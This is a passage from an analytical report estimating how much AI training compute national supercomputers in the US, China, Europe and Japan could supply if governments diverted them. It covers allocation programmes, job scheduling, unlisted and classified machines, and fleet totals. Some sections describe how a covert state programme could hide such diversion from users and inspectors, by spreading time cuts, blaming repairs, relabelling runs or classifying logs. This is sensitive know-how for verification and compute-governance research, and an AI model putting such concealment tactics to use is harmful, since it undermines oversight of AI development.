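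A run of 10^25 operations on Frontier would take more than three times ALCC's limit. The discretionary 10%, about 6.7 million node-hours a year, comes closer to covering it. Centre directors normally use this time for small grants that let teams test their software before applying to INCITE. But they award it all year and don't have to go through INCITE's panels, so it is probably the easiest part for a government to redirect.

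The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body, helps pay for machines such as LUMI and JUPITER. It awards the EU's share of their time after expert review, and the host countries award the rest. Its separate calls for AI range from small trials, where applicants get an answer within days, to projects above 50,000 GPU-hours. In one of the biggest AI awards, a 2024 competition gave four start-ups 2 million GPU-hours each on LUMI or Leonardo, an Italian machine. Each grant supplies about 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of a training run of 10^25 operations.

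China's national supercomputing centres publish much less, and no public list like INCITE's shows who holds how much computing time. The science ministry approved the centres, and local governments paid for much of the hardware. Universities run some of them, and companies can buy time. Selected teams can get almost a whole machine for a short test, as the BaGuaLu team did on Sunway and the Earth-observation team did on LineShine. No public evidence suggests that any one team has had thousands of nodes on either machine for months.

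### Queues, priorities and time limits

An allocation doesn't usually come with its own nodes. Users submit jobs, each requesting a number of nodes and a maximum running time, and a program called the scheduler decides which job starts next. At Argonne, the ALCF's *Queue and Scheduling Policy* gives larger jobs higher priority, and short jobs gain priority faster than long ones. Priority also depends on the type of project and whether it has any allocated time left.

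Large jobs need the scheduler's help to start. Suppose a machine has 1,000 nodes, a running job occupies 700 of them for another six hours, and the next job in line needs all 1,000. Leaving the 300 free nodes empty would waste 1,800 node-hours, but giving them to any small job in the queue might keep the large job from ever starting. The usual compromise is *backfill*, which lets a lower-priority job go first if it will finish within the six hours. The Austrian research cluster VSC uses this method. DOE has also set its centres targets for the share of time that goes to very large jobs. OLCF's *High Performance Computing Facility Operational Assessment, FY 2011* records a target of 40% for that year.

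Backfill works only if every job has an end time, so nearly all shared machines limit how long a job can run. The limit was 12 hours for Huginn's jobs on Frontier and 48 hours for Apertus on Alps. VSC allows three days. ARL DSRC, a US Army centre, gives its high-priority projects up to a week and has a separate queue for urgent ones, according to its *Queue Summary*.

A training run that takes months must therefore save its state, stop and queue again many times. The table shows the calendar time for a run that needs 60 days of actual training, if every restart takes half an hour.

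| Wait before each job | 12-hour limit | 48-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 63 days | 61 days |
| 12 hours | 125 days | 76 days |
| 36 hours | 250 days | 106 days |

Waiting delays the run but doesn't use up its grant. The restarts do, though they take only 4% of the time even under the 12-hour limit. Operators can remove the waits by reserving nodes. ALCF accepts requests for reservations when work doesn't fit the normal policy, and the Swiss centre moved extra nodes to its AI platform for Apertus. In 2022 several hundred GPUs on Jean Zay, a French national machine, were set aside for more than three months to train BLOOM. So job limits would hold back an ordinary research group far more than a project with the operator's support.

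The scheduler also keeps these machines busy, which leaves few idle nodes to take. Polaris, a smaller Argonne machine, was available 97.7% of the time in 2024 and 94.7% utilised, according to ALCF. Planned maintenance took about a week of the year. The unused 5% consists of scattered gaps, which are of little use to a training job that needs thousands of nodes at once.

### Scaling up Lucie's grant

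Lucie 7B, an open French language model with 7 billion parameters, is a well-documented case of training on a shared machine. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, report that the run used 574,564 H100-hours on Jean Zay over about three months. Jean Zay's H100 partition has 1,456 chips, which could supply 12.75 million hours a year running continuously, and users get about 11.39 million of them. Lucie therefore used 4.5% of a year's theoretical maximum, or 5% of the hours users get. During the three months, it used the equivalent of about 260 chips running continuously, or 18% of the partition.

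The number of operations depends on the number of tokens. Léobet and colleagues give 2.3 trillion tokens after repeated passes, but *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) gives 2.3 trillion for the raw data and 3.1 trillion with repeats. With 3.1 trillion tokens and six operations per parameter per token, the training took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, an average of 63 TFLOPS per chip, or only 6% of peak. Apertus averaged 21% on similar chips, including overheads. Some of Lucie's hours may have gone to tests or repeated work.

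A 10^25 run is about 77 times as large. The table shows how long it would take on the H100 partition, first with a yearly grant the size of Lucie's and then with all the chips running all year.

| Time obtained each year | At Lucie's speed per chip | At Apertus's speed per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 574,564 H100-hours | 77 years | 23 years |
| 12.75 million H100-hours | 3.5 years | 1 year |

An ordinary grant on a machine of this size is useless for such a run. Even a complete takeover would take about a year, at the speed of a well-tuned program. On larger machines the same percentage of the time goes much further:

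| Machine | 5% of the machine | Whole machine |
|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, H100 partition | 21 years | 1 year |
| Alps | 2.8 years | 51 days |
| Frontier | 1.8 years | 40 days |
| JUPITER | 1.3 years | 23 days |

The first, second and fourth rows use Apertus's speed. Frontier's row assumes 25% of peak speed for a small share of the machine and 20% for the whole machine, because its speed per chip falls in very large jobs. JUPITER's whole-machine figure is optimistic for the same reason.

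A government could also choose something in between. A fifth of Frontier, at 25% of peak, would finish a 10^25 run in a little over five months, and four fifths of the machine would still be there for everyone else. *Interrante-Grant and colleagues* describe a similar share in ordinary use:

 a training run on 128 of the 316 nodes in one cluster at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, whose computing centre serves thousands of users. In *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), they report that training speed rose roughly in line with the number of nodes.

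### What a takeover would cost

Using all of Frontier for forty days takes 9 million node-hours, about as much as 13 average ALCC awards. The Department of Energy requests $490 million for the Oak Ridge and Argonne centres together in its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. If Oak Ridge gets half, forty days of its budget is about $27 million, a small sum for a government, and that budget also pays for upgrades.

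The disruption to other users would be harder to hide. In a 2024 OLCF survey, 74% of the 860 respondents had used Frontier that year, so at least 600 people would notice if it closed for six weeks. INCITE also gives every project a specialist from the centre's staff, who usually looks after four or five projects. These specialists would know which projects had stopped, and any specialist or user might tell outsiders.

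A smaller cut would attract less attention, because researchers are used to losing time. INCITE's committee often awards less than a team requested, and the centres can reassign time that a project is slow to use. Under the DOE Office of Science's *Allocation Reduction Information*, an ALCC project that has used less than a tenth of its allocation by November loses a quarter of its remaining time. If a covert program took 9 million node-hours evenly from every Frontier project over a year, each would lose about an eighth of its time, and the centre could blame repairs.

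Sharing a machine also leaves records. INCITE publishes the name, leader and size of each award, project leaders file quarterly reports, and the scheduler logs every job. These records would make it hard for a laboratory to divert a machine without its own government's knowledge. They are a much weaker obstacle when the government is the one diverting it, since it could list the training run as a physics project or classify the logs. A state with a suitable machine that has no outside users would not face this problem.

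### When governments changed the priorities

Governments can redirect computing time quickly, as they did during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 the White House, IBM and DOE set up the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, through which national laboratories, universities and companies offered time for research on the virus. Researchers submitted a single short proposal, and a joint panel matched accepted proposals to machines, often within days. The consortium grew to more than 40 members and supported around a hundred projects. In Japan, RIKEN put part of Fugaku to work on the virus in April 2020, almost a year before the machine opened to ordinary users.

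Emergency powers of this kind are now part of the normal rules. ALCC's purposes include responding to national emergencies, and EuroHPC's founding regulation lets the EU give its share of the time directly to work it considers essential in a crisis or for security and defence. But the pandemic is weak evidence of how users would react to a long takeover, because most of the work consisted of many separate jobs, such as testing drug compounds one by one, that fit easily around other projects. The effort was also public and popular.

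The Genesis Mission is a closer match, because its purpose is AI. President Trump's executive order of November 2025 told the energy secretary to identify federal computing resources for it, including the Department of Energy's (DOE) own supercomputers. Lockwood quotes the order's call for a platform that could support large-scale model training, but argues that the mission mostly redirects existing money. The mission had 297 projects by October 2026, according to DOE's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Darío Gil, the DOE official in charge, told FedScoop that some scientists' software already books supercomputer time automatically.

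So far the mission has taken research money from other work, but apparently little machine time from Frontier's and Aurora's users. In its budget request, DOE would cut its computer-science research by two fifths, and it links the overall fall in research funding to moving some work into the department-wide AI initiative. It also promises "full operations and competitive allocation" for Frontier and Aurora. INCITE's share for 2027 is still up to 60%, according to OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026).

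DOE got the extra computing mainly from new machines. The timeline in *Advanced Scientific Computing Research (ASCR)* (Finkel, 2026) shows Lux, Equinox and Solstice operating alongside Frontier and Aurora. Argonne is also planning a 100,000-GPU centre that private investors would largely finance (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). This suggests that a government with money and access to chips would rather buy new machines than take existing ones from its scientists. An agreement that limited chip purchases would make the existing machines more attractive.

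### Values for the estimate

A single large grant would provide 2% to 5% of the machine. Redirecting one allocation programme would provide roughly 10% to 25%, and a full takeover more than 95%. The takeover figure is this high because the shares of peak performance used here already allow for breakdowns.

The middle option is probably the most useful to a state that can plan a year ahead. ALCC's 20 million node-hours on Frontier would supply about 2.8 × 10^25 operations at 25% of peak. DOE makes new awards of that time every July, so it could skip one call without taking back any time it had already granted.

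## Unlisted, withdrawn and classified machines

The estimates so far mostly cover machines whose owners publish their size. A state that wanted to hide AI training would have good reason to use one whose size is unpublished. China has at least three supercomputers with FP64 peaks above 1 exaFLOPS that have never appeared on the TOP500, and American intelligence agencies buy computers that they don't describe at all. Adding up a country's listed machines can therefore understate its computing capacity several times over.

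### What the TOP500 leaves out

Owners nominate their own machines by sending TOP500 an HPL result and details of the manufacturer, site, processors and memory. The organisers then contact a random sample of sites to check the details. This may catch a false entry, but it can't reveal a machine that nobody submitted, and TOP500 describes the ranking as covering only systems "known to us".

The rules also require a system to be general-purpose and stay in service for an extended period, which would exclude a special-purpose code-breaking machine. HPL must run entirely in 64-bit arithmetic, so an HPL-MxP score does not count, and a cluster of chips without FP64 units, such as Google's TPUs, practically cannot qualify.

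The submission form has no field for BF16 or FP8 speed, and the separate HPL-MxP ranking is optional. For most of the 500 systems, outsiders therefore have to work out the 16-bit peak from the type and number of chips.

A machine doesn't have to be very large to make the TOP500. In November 2026 the last place on the list went to a machine with 2.857 petaFLOPS, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). Microsoft's Eagle gets about 39 TFLOPS on HPL per H100, so a cluster of about 75 H100s would qualify. Most cloud and AI companies own far larger clusters and don't submit them. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) cites Pilz and colleagues' finding that xAI's Colossus cluster was probably already more powerful than El Capitan in 2025. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher, told Reuters that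 if the big cloud companies took part, LineShine "would not crack the top five".

### China's withdrawal

For several years China had more machines on the list than any other country. The counts in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *Supercomputing icon warns that China could have the world's fastest supercomputers*, the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, TOP500, the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) and Xinhua.

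| List | Chinese systems | American systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 202 | 143 |
| June 2022 | 173 | 126 |
| June 2025 | 46 | 173 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 163 |

Much of this fall could have happened without anyone switching off a machine. Each edition adds faster systems and drops the slowest, so a country that submits few systems gradually disappears from the list. The speed needed for last place rose by 7.3% between June and November 2026.

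Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting results. Lockwood dates it to 2016, Jon Peddie Research (2026) to 2019, Tom's Hardware to about 2021, Pilz and colleagues to 2022 and Reuters to 2023. They probably differ on what counts as stopping. Sunway TaihuLight, China's last record-breaking entry before LineShine, joined the list in 2016, but smaller Chinese systems kept appearing for years, and some universities were still submitting results in 2022.

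*Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, published in 2021 by the trade publication The Next Platform, was the first detailed report of what China was holding back. It reported that two Chinese machines had run HPL in March of that year: the newer Sunway machine and one with Phytium processors, better known as Tianhe-3. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese Supercomputers Break Exascale Barrier*, each had a peak of 1.3 exaFLOPS and reached about 1.05 on HPL. Frontier did not pass 1 exaFLOPS on the list until 2022, so China was apparently first by about a year but let the United States take the credit.

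Most explanations start with American export controls. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The US government restricted Chinese access to Intel's supercomputer processors in 2015. In 2019 it blacklisted five Chinese supercomputing organisations over military and nuclear work, according to Asia Financial. In April 2021, a month after the reported HPL runs, it added Phytium, Sunway and the centres that host their machines to the list.

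Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500, said Chinese colleagues told him they did not have permission to submit to the list. In an interview with Ling, *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, he speculated that holding first place might provoke further US restrictions. An unnamed Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that the research institutions had "indefinitely halted" sending data. In the same article, the geographer Zhou Yu doubted there was a general order to stop, because some universities were still taking part.

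At the ISC conference in June 2026, James Lin, vice director of the supercomputing centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, showed a slide that matched Chinese TOP500 entries to institutions on the Entity List. According to Lockwood, he was arguing that the United States had turned the ranking into a "hitlist". The match is limited evidence for that claim, because the centres with the biggest machines are also the most likely to do military work, and the United States might well have blacklisted them even without the ranking.

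The Next Platform also suggested that China may have leaked the news instead of publishing a score so that it could be first without giving a number that Frontier would soon beat. Frontier was about to arrive with an expected 1.3 exaFLOPS on HPL.

### LineShine and a partial return

LineShine entered the list at number 1 in June 2026. The headlines overstated the surprise, because several preprints had described the machine months earlier and officials in Shenzhen had talked about 2 exaFLOPS. Jon Peddie Research had pointed out at the time that nobody had verified that figure. LineShine then scored 2.198 exaFLOPS on the HPL benchmark.

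The policy probably changed partly because LineShine's processors are Chinese designs, so another round of export controls would hurt its owners less than it would have hurt a centre using Intel or Nvidia hardware. Its designers also told Dongarra that they had built it without government funding and therefore felt free to submit it, according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*. The funding claim is hard to reconcile with the machine's location in a national supercomputing centre. Lockwood notes that nobody at ISC named another sponsor, and he heard that the designers had to fight officials for permission to submit.

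If that story is right, LineShine's entry shows that one centre won an argument, and is only weak evidence of whether other Chinese owners will follow. The November list fits this reading, as TOP500 (2026) notes that no other big system from China was reported. The state-owned operator China Telecom did enter a new cloud system with Chinese Hygon processors and MetaX accelerators, but nothing suggests that Sunway, Tianhe-3 or CNIS will appear. Lockwood also reports that the ranking's new governors will come from the United States, Japan, Europe and the Middle East, with nobody from China.

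### How outsiders find the missing machines

Papers by the machines' own users are the best source. Entrants for the Gordon Bell Prize have to state the number format, the share of the machine used and how they measured speed, and they want the judges to believe them. The 2021 simulation by Liu and colleagues showed that the newer Sunway machine had at least 41.9 million cores. Such figures are usually sound, but a government could allow entries for one machine and keep another out of the competition.

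CNIS is publicly known only because Zhou and colleagues described it in a preprint about a model they had trained on it. They give its node count, peak speeds and memory, but not its city, owner or chip maker. They call its host processors "64-bit CISC-based", an indirect way of saying x86, the type that Intel and AMD make, and its accelerators run software compatible with AMD's. Both details fit Hygon, a Chinese company that makes x86 processors and AMD-like accelerators. Hygon's partner Sugon was building the third of China's planned exascale machines, so CNIS may be that machine or its successor, though nothing published confirms it.

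One preprint about reactor steel, *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, describes four Chinese systems in a few paragraphs. Three of them deserve attention here:

- **Tianhe-3** has more than 110,000 nodes. Each has one MT-3000 processor, with a peak of 11.5 TFLOPS in FP64, and 128 GB of ordinary DDR4 memory.
- **ORISE** has 7,086 nodes with four Hygon accelerators each, and an FP64 peak of 0.2 exaFLOPS.
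- **Tecorigin** has 512 nodes with eight Chinese accelerators each, and a 16-bit peak of 1.31 exaFLOPS.

Published figures for these machines need checking against one another. The preprint gives Tianhe-3 a total peak of 1.6 exaFLOPS, but 110,000 processors at 11.5 TFLOPS make only 1.27 exaFLOPS, and reaching 1.6 would take about 139,000 nodes. LineShine has 20,480 nodes in Zhou and colleagues' description of the "full machine", 22,680 in the HPL run and 23,552 in Lockwood's notes. Lockwood's *New Sunway* lists two published FP32 peaks for the Sunway processor, 14.0 and 27.6 TFLOPS. Node counts and FP64 totals seem to be accurate to within about 25%, while the speed in a less common format can be wrong by a factor of two.

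Papers can also reveal a machine's power use. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) gives the MT-3000's efficiency as 45.4 billion FP64 operations per second per watt. At 11.5 TFLOPS, each processor would draw about 250 watts, and 110,000 processors would draw 28 megawatts. The paper covers running trained language models on the newest Tianhe generation, so somebody is at least adapting AI software to these chips.

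Procurement notices come earliest, often more than a year before a machine runs, and can be accurate. The Korean institute KISTI ordered 8,496 GH200 chips in 2025. The machine, HANGANG, entered the November 2026 list in twelfth place with 342.6 petaFLOPS. At Alps's HPL speed per chip, this corresponds to about 8,200 chips, within 4% of the order. But an order only shows what a buyer intended, and a government can keep a sensitive purchase off its public tender site.

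Conference talks are better for finding out whether a machine works. Lockwood's Sunway notes cite an HPCwire report of a 2021 talk that described three Chinese exascale systems, two operational and one delayed. Lockwood also reconstructed a plausible layout of LineShine's network from slides that Yutong Lu, the machine's chief designer, presented at ISC in 2026. Speakers choose what to omit, and Lu did not say who had made the processors. Visits by experts have similar limits. Dongarra wrote the fullest public account of LineShine, but his report gives its HPCG score as 22.0 petaFLOPS in the text and 21.0 in a table.

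Anonymous sources are the hardest to judge. The 2021 exascale story rested on one, according to Data Center Dynamics, but it has held up well. Later papers put Sunway's peak at 1.4 to 1.5 exaFLOPS, slightly above the story's 1.3. Claims without figures are much less useful. In December 2023 the centre in Guangzhou unveiled Tianhe Xingyi, which Tom's Hardware says may be exascale and may use the MT-3000. Nobody has published its size, and it could share enough hardware with Tianhe-3 that counting both would be a mistake. China's ranking of its 100 fastest machines doesn't help, because it names neither the first-place machine nor its operator.

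### Classified machines

El Capitan is the reverse of CNIS in that its size is public, down to its core count and power draw, while most of its work is secret. It belongs to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the government uses it to develop and maintain American nuclear weapons. Livermore also has Tuolumne, a smaller machine with the same chips, for unclassified research.

Before El Capitan moved to classified work in 2025, researchers from Livermore, AMD and Columbia University ran a protein-folding network across most of the machine to produce training data for other models. There is no public account of a large language model being trained on it, but this is weak evidence that none has been, because weapons scientists would have no reason to publish the work. At 20% of its BF16 peak, El Capitan would perform 10^25 operations in 13 days, and only staff with security clearances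 would notice the gap in its normal schedule.

More is public about Venado at Los Alamos. It has 2,560 GH200 chips, for a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 exaFLOPS. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models there for researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. Venado moved to a classified network later that year. The arrangement is for running a finished model, which takes far less computing than training one. A training run of 10^25 operations would take the whole machine about seven months at the speed Apertus averaged.

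Some centres do both open and classified work. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, mentioned earlier for its 128-node training run, serves users with several levels of security clearance. Interrante-Grant and colleagues trained their model, which has up to 350 million parameters, on 202 million functions from compiled programs. Models like this could help analysts study software without its source code. The Defense Department funded the work and cleared the paper for release. The cluster ranked 114th on the TOP500 in June 2025. A centre can therefore publish AI work done on a listed machine while also running classified projects that outsiders know nothing about.

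Intelligence agencies don't list their largest computers, and the best public clue to their size is spending. In 2021 Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a ten-year, $2 billion contract to supply the US National Security Agency with high-performance computing, including systems for AI. El Capitan cost about $600 million. If a third of the contract bought hardware at El Capitan's price, it would have a 16-bit peak of about 49 exaFLOPS, slightly more than El Capitan's 44. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, because the contract also covers services, and AI chips now cost much less for the same speed.

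### How wrong a total from the list could be

For China, the known machines allow a rough estimate. The table leaves out the 17 smaller Chinese systems on the November 2026 list. Peaks are in exaFLOPS. The 16-bit figures for Tianhe-3 and ORISE are guesses that assume 16-bit speed is four times FP64 speed, as it is on LineShine and the newer Sunway.

| Machine | On the TOP500 | FP64 peak | 16-bit peak |
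|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | yes | 2.74 | 10.9 |
| CNIS | no | 1.47 | 21.2 |
| Tianhe-3 | no | 1.3 to 1.6 | 5 to 6 |
| New Sunway | no | 1.42 | 5.7 |
| Tecorigin | no | not published | 1.3 |
| ORISE | no | 0.2 | 0.8 |

LineShine accounts for a little over a third of the FP64 peak in this table but only about a quarter of the 16-bit peak. Counting only listed machines would therefore capture about a quarter of the known AI capacity of China's large scientific machines. The error was far larger before June 2026, when China's fastest listed machine was TaihuLight, with an FP64 peak of 0.125 exaFLOPS. The newer Sunway machine alone had eleven times as much.

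These figures are minimums because they include only publicly described machines. They omit Tianhe Xingyi and any Chinese counterpart to the NSA's computers.

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and overcount, by converting HPL scores into AI speed at a typical ratio. El Capitan's 16-bit peak is 24 times its HPL score. Applying that ratio to LineShine gives 54 exaFLOPS, about five times its real 16-bit peak. By coincidence, this is fairly close to the combined total of about 45 exaFLOPS for the machines in the table, so an analyst who made both mistakes would get a reasonable Chinese total but be badly wrong about every machine in it. Old entries are a smaller source of overcounting, because an owner who retires a machine may not tell the organisers, even though they ask to be told.

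The list covers the large American science machines well. The main gap among government computers is the intelligence agencies, which, judging by the $2 billion contract, could have about as much 16-bit speed as El Capitan. But the list is nearly useless as a guide to all American AI computing. All 500 systems add up to 19.57 exaFLOPS on HPL. Even if they all had El Capitan's ratio of 16-bit peak to HPL speed, their combined 16-bit peak would be about 480 exaFLOPS, or 3% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted. Newer AI chips have higher ratios, but doubling the figure would still leave 94% of the world's AI computing off the list.

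## What each country's machines add up to

China's three largest known science machines could perform roughly 5 × 10^25 training operations if the government took them over for 90 days. The American machines could perform about three times as many. Both fleets are tiny compared with the world's stock of AI chips. They look much larger next to most of the models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2026, which each took less than 10^26 operations to train.

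### The arithmetic for China

LineShine, CNIS and the newer Sunway machine have a combined 16-bit peak of about 38 exaFLOPS, or some 38,000 H100-equivalents. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds. If LineShine trains at 12% of its peak and the program gets the whole machine, it performs

10.9 × 10^18 × 0.12 × 1 × 7.78 × 10^6 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations.

The table does the same for all three machines, using a low, middle and high share of peak for each. The shares already allow for time lost to failures.

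| Machine | 16-bit peak (exaFLOPS) | H100-equivalents | Share of peak (low, middle, high) | Operations in 90 days (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 10.9 | 11,000 | 10%, 12%, 15% | 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 × 10^25 |
| CNIS | 21.2 | 21,400 | 15%, 20%, 30% | 2.5, 3.3, 4.9 × 10^25 |
| New Sunway | 5.7 | 5,800 | 11%, 13%, 16% | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 × 10^25 |
| Total | 37.8 | 38,200 | 13%, 17%, 24% | 3.8, 4.9, 6.9 × 10^25 |

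The LineShine row has the best evidence. If the machine sustained the 1.54 exaFLOPS it reached in the Earth-observation test, it would perform 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. It would probably perform slightly fewer when training a language model.

CNIS supplies two thirds of the middle Chinese total, but its row has the weakest evidence. Its shares come from AMD machines and from a test that may have run on the same chips. The only training speed published for CNIS by name is the 1.05 exaFLOPS that Zhou and colleagues reached in FP32. At that speed, CNIS would supply 0.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, and the Chinese total would fall by half, to 2.4 × 10^25. A program is unlikely to be limited to that speed, since the chips are seven times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, but that total is a reasonable floor.

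Tianhe-3, ORISE and Tecorigin would add about a fifth to the combined peak, and machines that nobody has described would add an unknown amount.

### Four fleets

The next table applies the formula to the large public machines of the United States, China, five European countries and Japan. The American machines are El Capitan, Aurora, Frontier, Lux and Venado. The European machines are JUPITER, Alps, Isambard-AI, LUMI and the H100 partition of Jean Zay. The Japanese machines are Fugaku and RIKEN's cluster of 2,130 Blackwell GPUs, assuming RIKEN finished it as planned.

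| | United States | China | Five European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak (exaFLOPS) | 100 | 38 | 45 | 7 |
| H100-equivalents | 101,000 | 38,000 | 46,000 | 7,000 |
| Share of peak (low, middle, high) | 15%, 21%, 30% | 13%, 17%, 24% | 13%, 18%, 25% | 13%, 19%, 27% |
| Operations in 90 days, full takeover, middle share | 1.6 × 10^26 | 4.9 × 10^25 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
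| The same, low to high share | 1.2 to 2.3 × 10^26 | 3.8 to 6.9 × 10^25 | 4.6 to 8.9 × 10^25 | 0.7 to 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Operations in 90 days with 20% of each machine, middle share | 3.2 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Largest single machine, full takeover, middle share | 6.9 × 10^25 (El Capitan) | 3.3 × 10^25 (CNIS) | 2.9 × 10^25 (JUPITER) | 0.8 × 10^25 (Blackwell cluster) |

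The shares in the table are averages over each fleet. Most GPU machines get a low share of 15%, a middle share of 20% or 21%, and a high share of 30%. Lux's middle share is 25% because it has only about 4,000 GPUs, and small jobs lose less to communication. JUPITER's is only 16% because a job on the whole machine would have to spread each sequence over several chips. Results on Alps, which has Nvidia chips, were close to the usual middle share. Apertus averaged 21% there, and Singh and colleagues reached 23% in a short test on 6,144 of its chips.

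Using a fifth of each machine may be more realistic than taking it over completely, because scientists would keep most of their computing time. The result would be slightly better than that row shows, because smaller jobs would run at a higher share of peak performance.

Five governments would have to conspire to reach the European column's total. In 90 days, Germany could get 2.9 × 10^25 operations by diverting JUPITER, Switzerland 1.7 × 10^25 from Alps, and Britain 0.9 × 10^25 from Isambard-AI. Italy isn't in the column, but its government would have more computing capacity than Switzerland's if it could commandeer HPC7, which belongs to the company Eni and has a 16-bit peak of 13.5 exaFLOPS.

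All four columns leave out smaller public machines, such as Tuolumne in California and Leonardo in Italy. They also include every chip in a machine, though some may not be available when the machine is new. A weather project described in *4D Parallelism Unlocks Exascale Bayesian Neural Networks for High-Fidelity Atmospheric Modeling* (2026) could use only about 5,200 of JUPITER's 5,884 nodes while the centre was finishing the machine.

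### Why the machines don't simply add

A country's total compute is usually more than it could use in a single training run, because runs rarely span two sites. The copies of the model have to exchange gradients at every step, and the links between cities are far slower than the network inside a machine.

Suppose a program trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on CNIS and wants to speed it up by adding LineShine. Each step processes 16 million tokens, about the largest batch on record for an open language model. At six operations per parameter per token, a step takes 9.6 × 10^18 operations:

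1. On CNIS alone, at 20% of peak, the step takes 2.3 seconds.
2. With LineShine's help, the arithmetic takes 1.7 seconds, so the second machine saves about half a second.
3. The two sites must now swap gradients. In BF16 these come to 200 GB, and sending them takes 4 seconds even over a dedicated link of 400 gigabits per second.

The combined run would be slower than CNIS alone. A larger model would not help, because the arithmetic and the gradients grow in proportion. A mixture of experts would make the problem worse, because the sites must exchange gradients for all the weights but each token uses only some of them.

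The sites could instead train separately for 100 steps and then average their models. The exchange would then add little to the training time, but the two copies would diverge between averages, and averaging them can lose some of what they have learned. The run that joined a Dutch machine to LUMI or Frontier trained a model of 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than a covert program would want.

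The largest single machine therefore limits the final training run, and the country's total compute limits the rest of the program's work. A Chinese program could train its main model on CNIS and generate training data on LineShine, since generating data doesn't require a fast link between the sites. LineShine may be the better machine for generating data. Memory bandwidth usually limits how fast a trained model can write text, and LineShine's high-bandwidth memory delivers about 181 petabytes per second in total, compared with 81 on CNIS.

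### Compared with the world's AI chips

Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and its *Largest AI Data Center* put it at 20.2 million by the end of March. The four fleets together have about 192,000, or 1% of the March total, and China's three machines have 0.2%. Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it probably misses most of the processors in the Chinese machines, as well as Aurora's and Fugaku's, but adding them would hardly change the total.

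A single company can have much more computing power than any of these fleets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 17 times the American fleet and 45 times the Chinese one. The five largest cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at that time, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The other 29% was over a hundred times the computing power of China's three machines.

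The gap is also widening. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth over the latest year at 2.6 times. The combined HPL speed of the TOP500 grew by only 4.4% between June and November 2026, according to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*. Only 27 new systems joined the list, a record low that Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links to AI data centres absorbing the new hardware. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and the four fleets don't grow, their share will drop from 1% to about 0.14% in two years.

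Even China has places other than supercomputers to train a model. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But inspectors would know from the start that such a site exists for AI, so it is a poor place for a secret program.

### Compared with the training runs of 2026

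The fleets look much larger next to a single training run. In December 2026, alongside Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took under 10^26 operations to train. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that these models included some that advanced the frontier, and that some took far fewer operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The 10^26 figure reportedly also covers the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

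The table shows how long the eight fastest machines would need for 10^26 operations, with a full takeover and the middle share of peak.

| Machine | Operations in 90 days | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 6.9 × 10^25 | 4 months |
| Aurora | 4.5 × 10^25 | 7 months |
| CNIS | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9 months |
| JUPITER | 2.9 × 10^25 | 10 months |
| Frontier | 2.2 × 10^25 | 13 months |
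| Lux | 1.9 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| Alps | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17 months |
| LineShine | 1.0 × 10^25 | 29 months |

A training run of 10^26 operations is conceivable, given most of a year on the right machine. None of the eight machines would reach that total in 90 days at the middle share of peak performance, though El Capitan would just reach it at 30%. All eight could reach 10^25 operations in 90 days. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers, down from the 10^26 it had supported for SB 53, a Californian AI law. McCandlish's reason was that the higher threshold could miss capable models.

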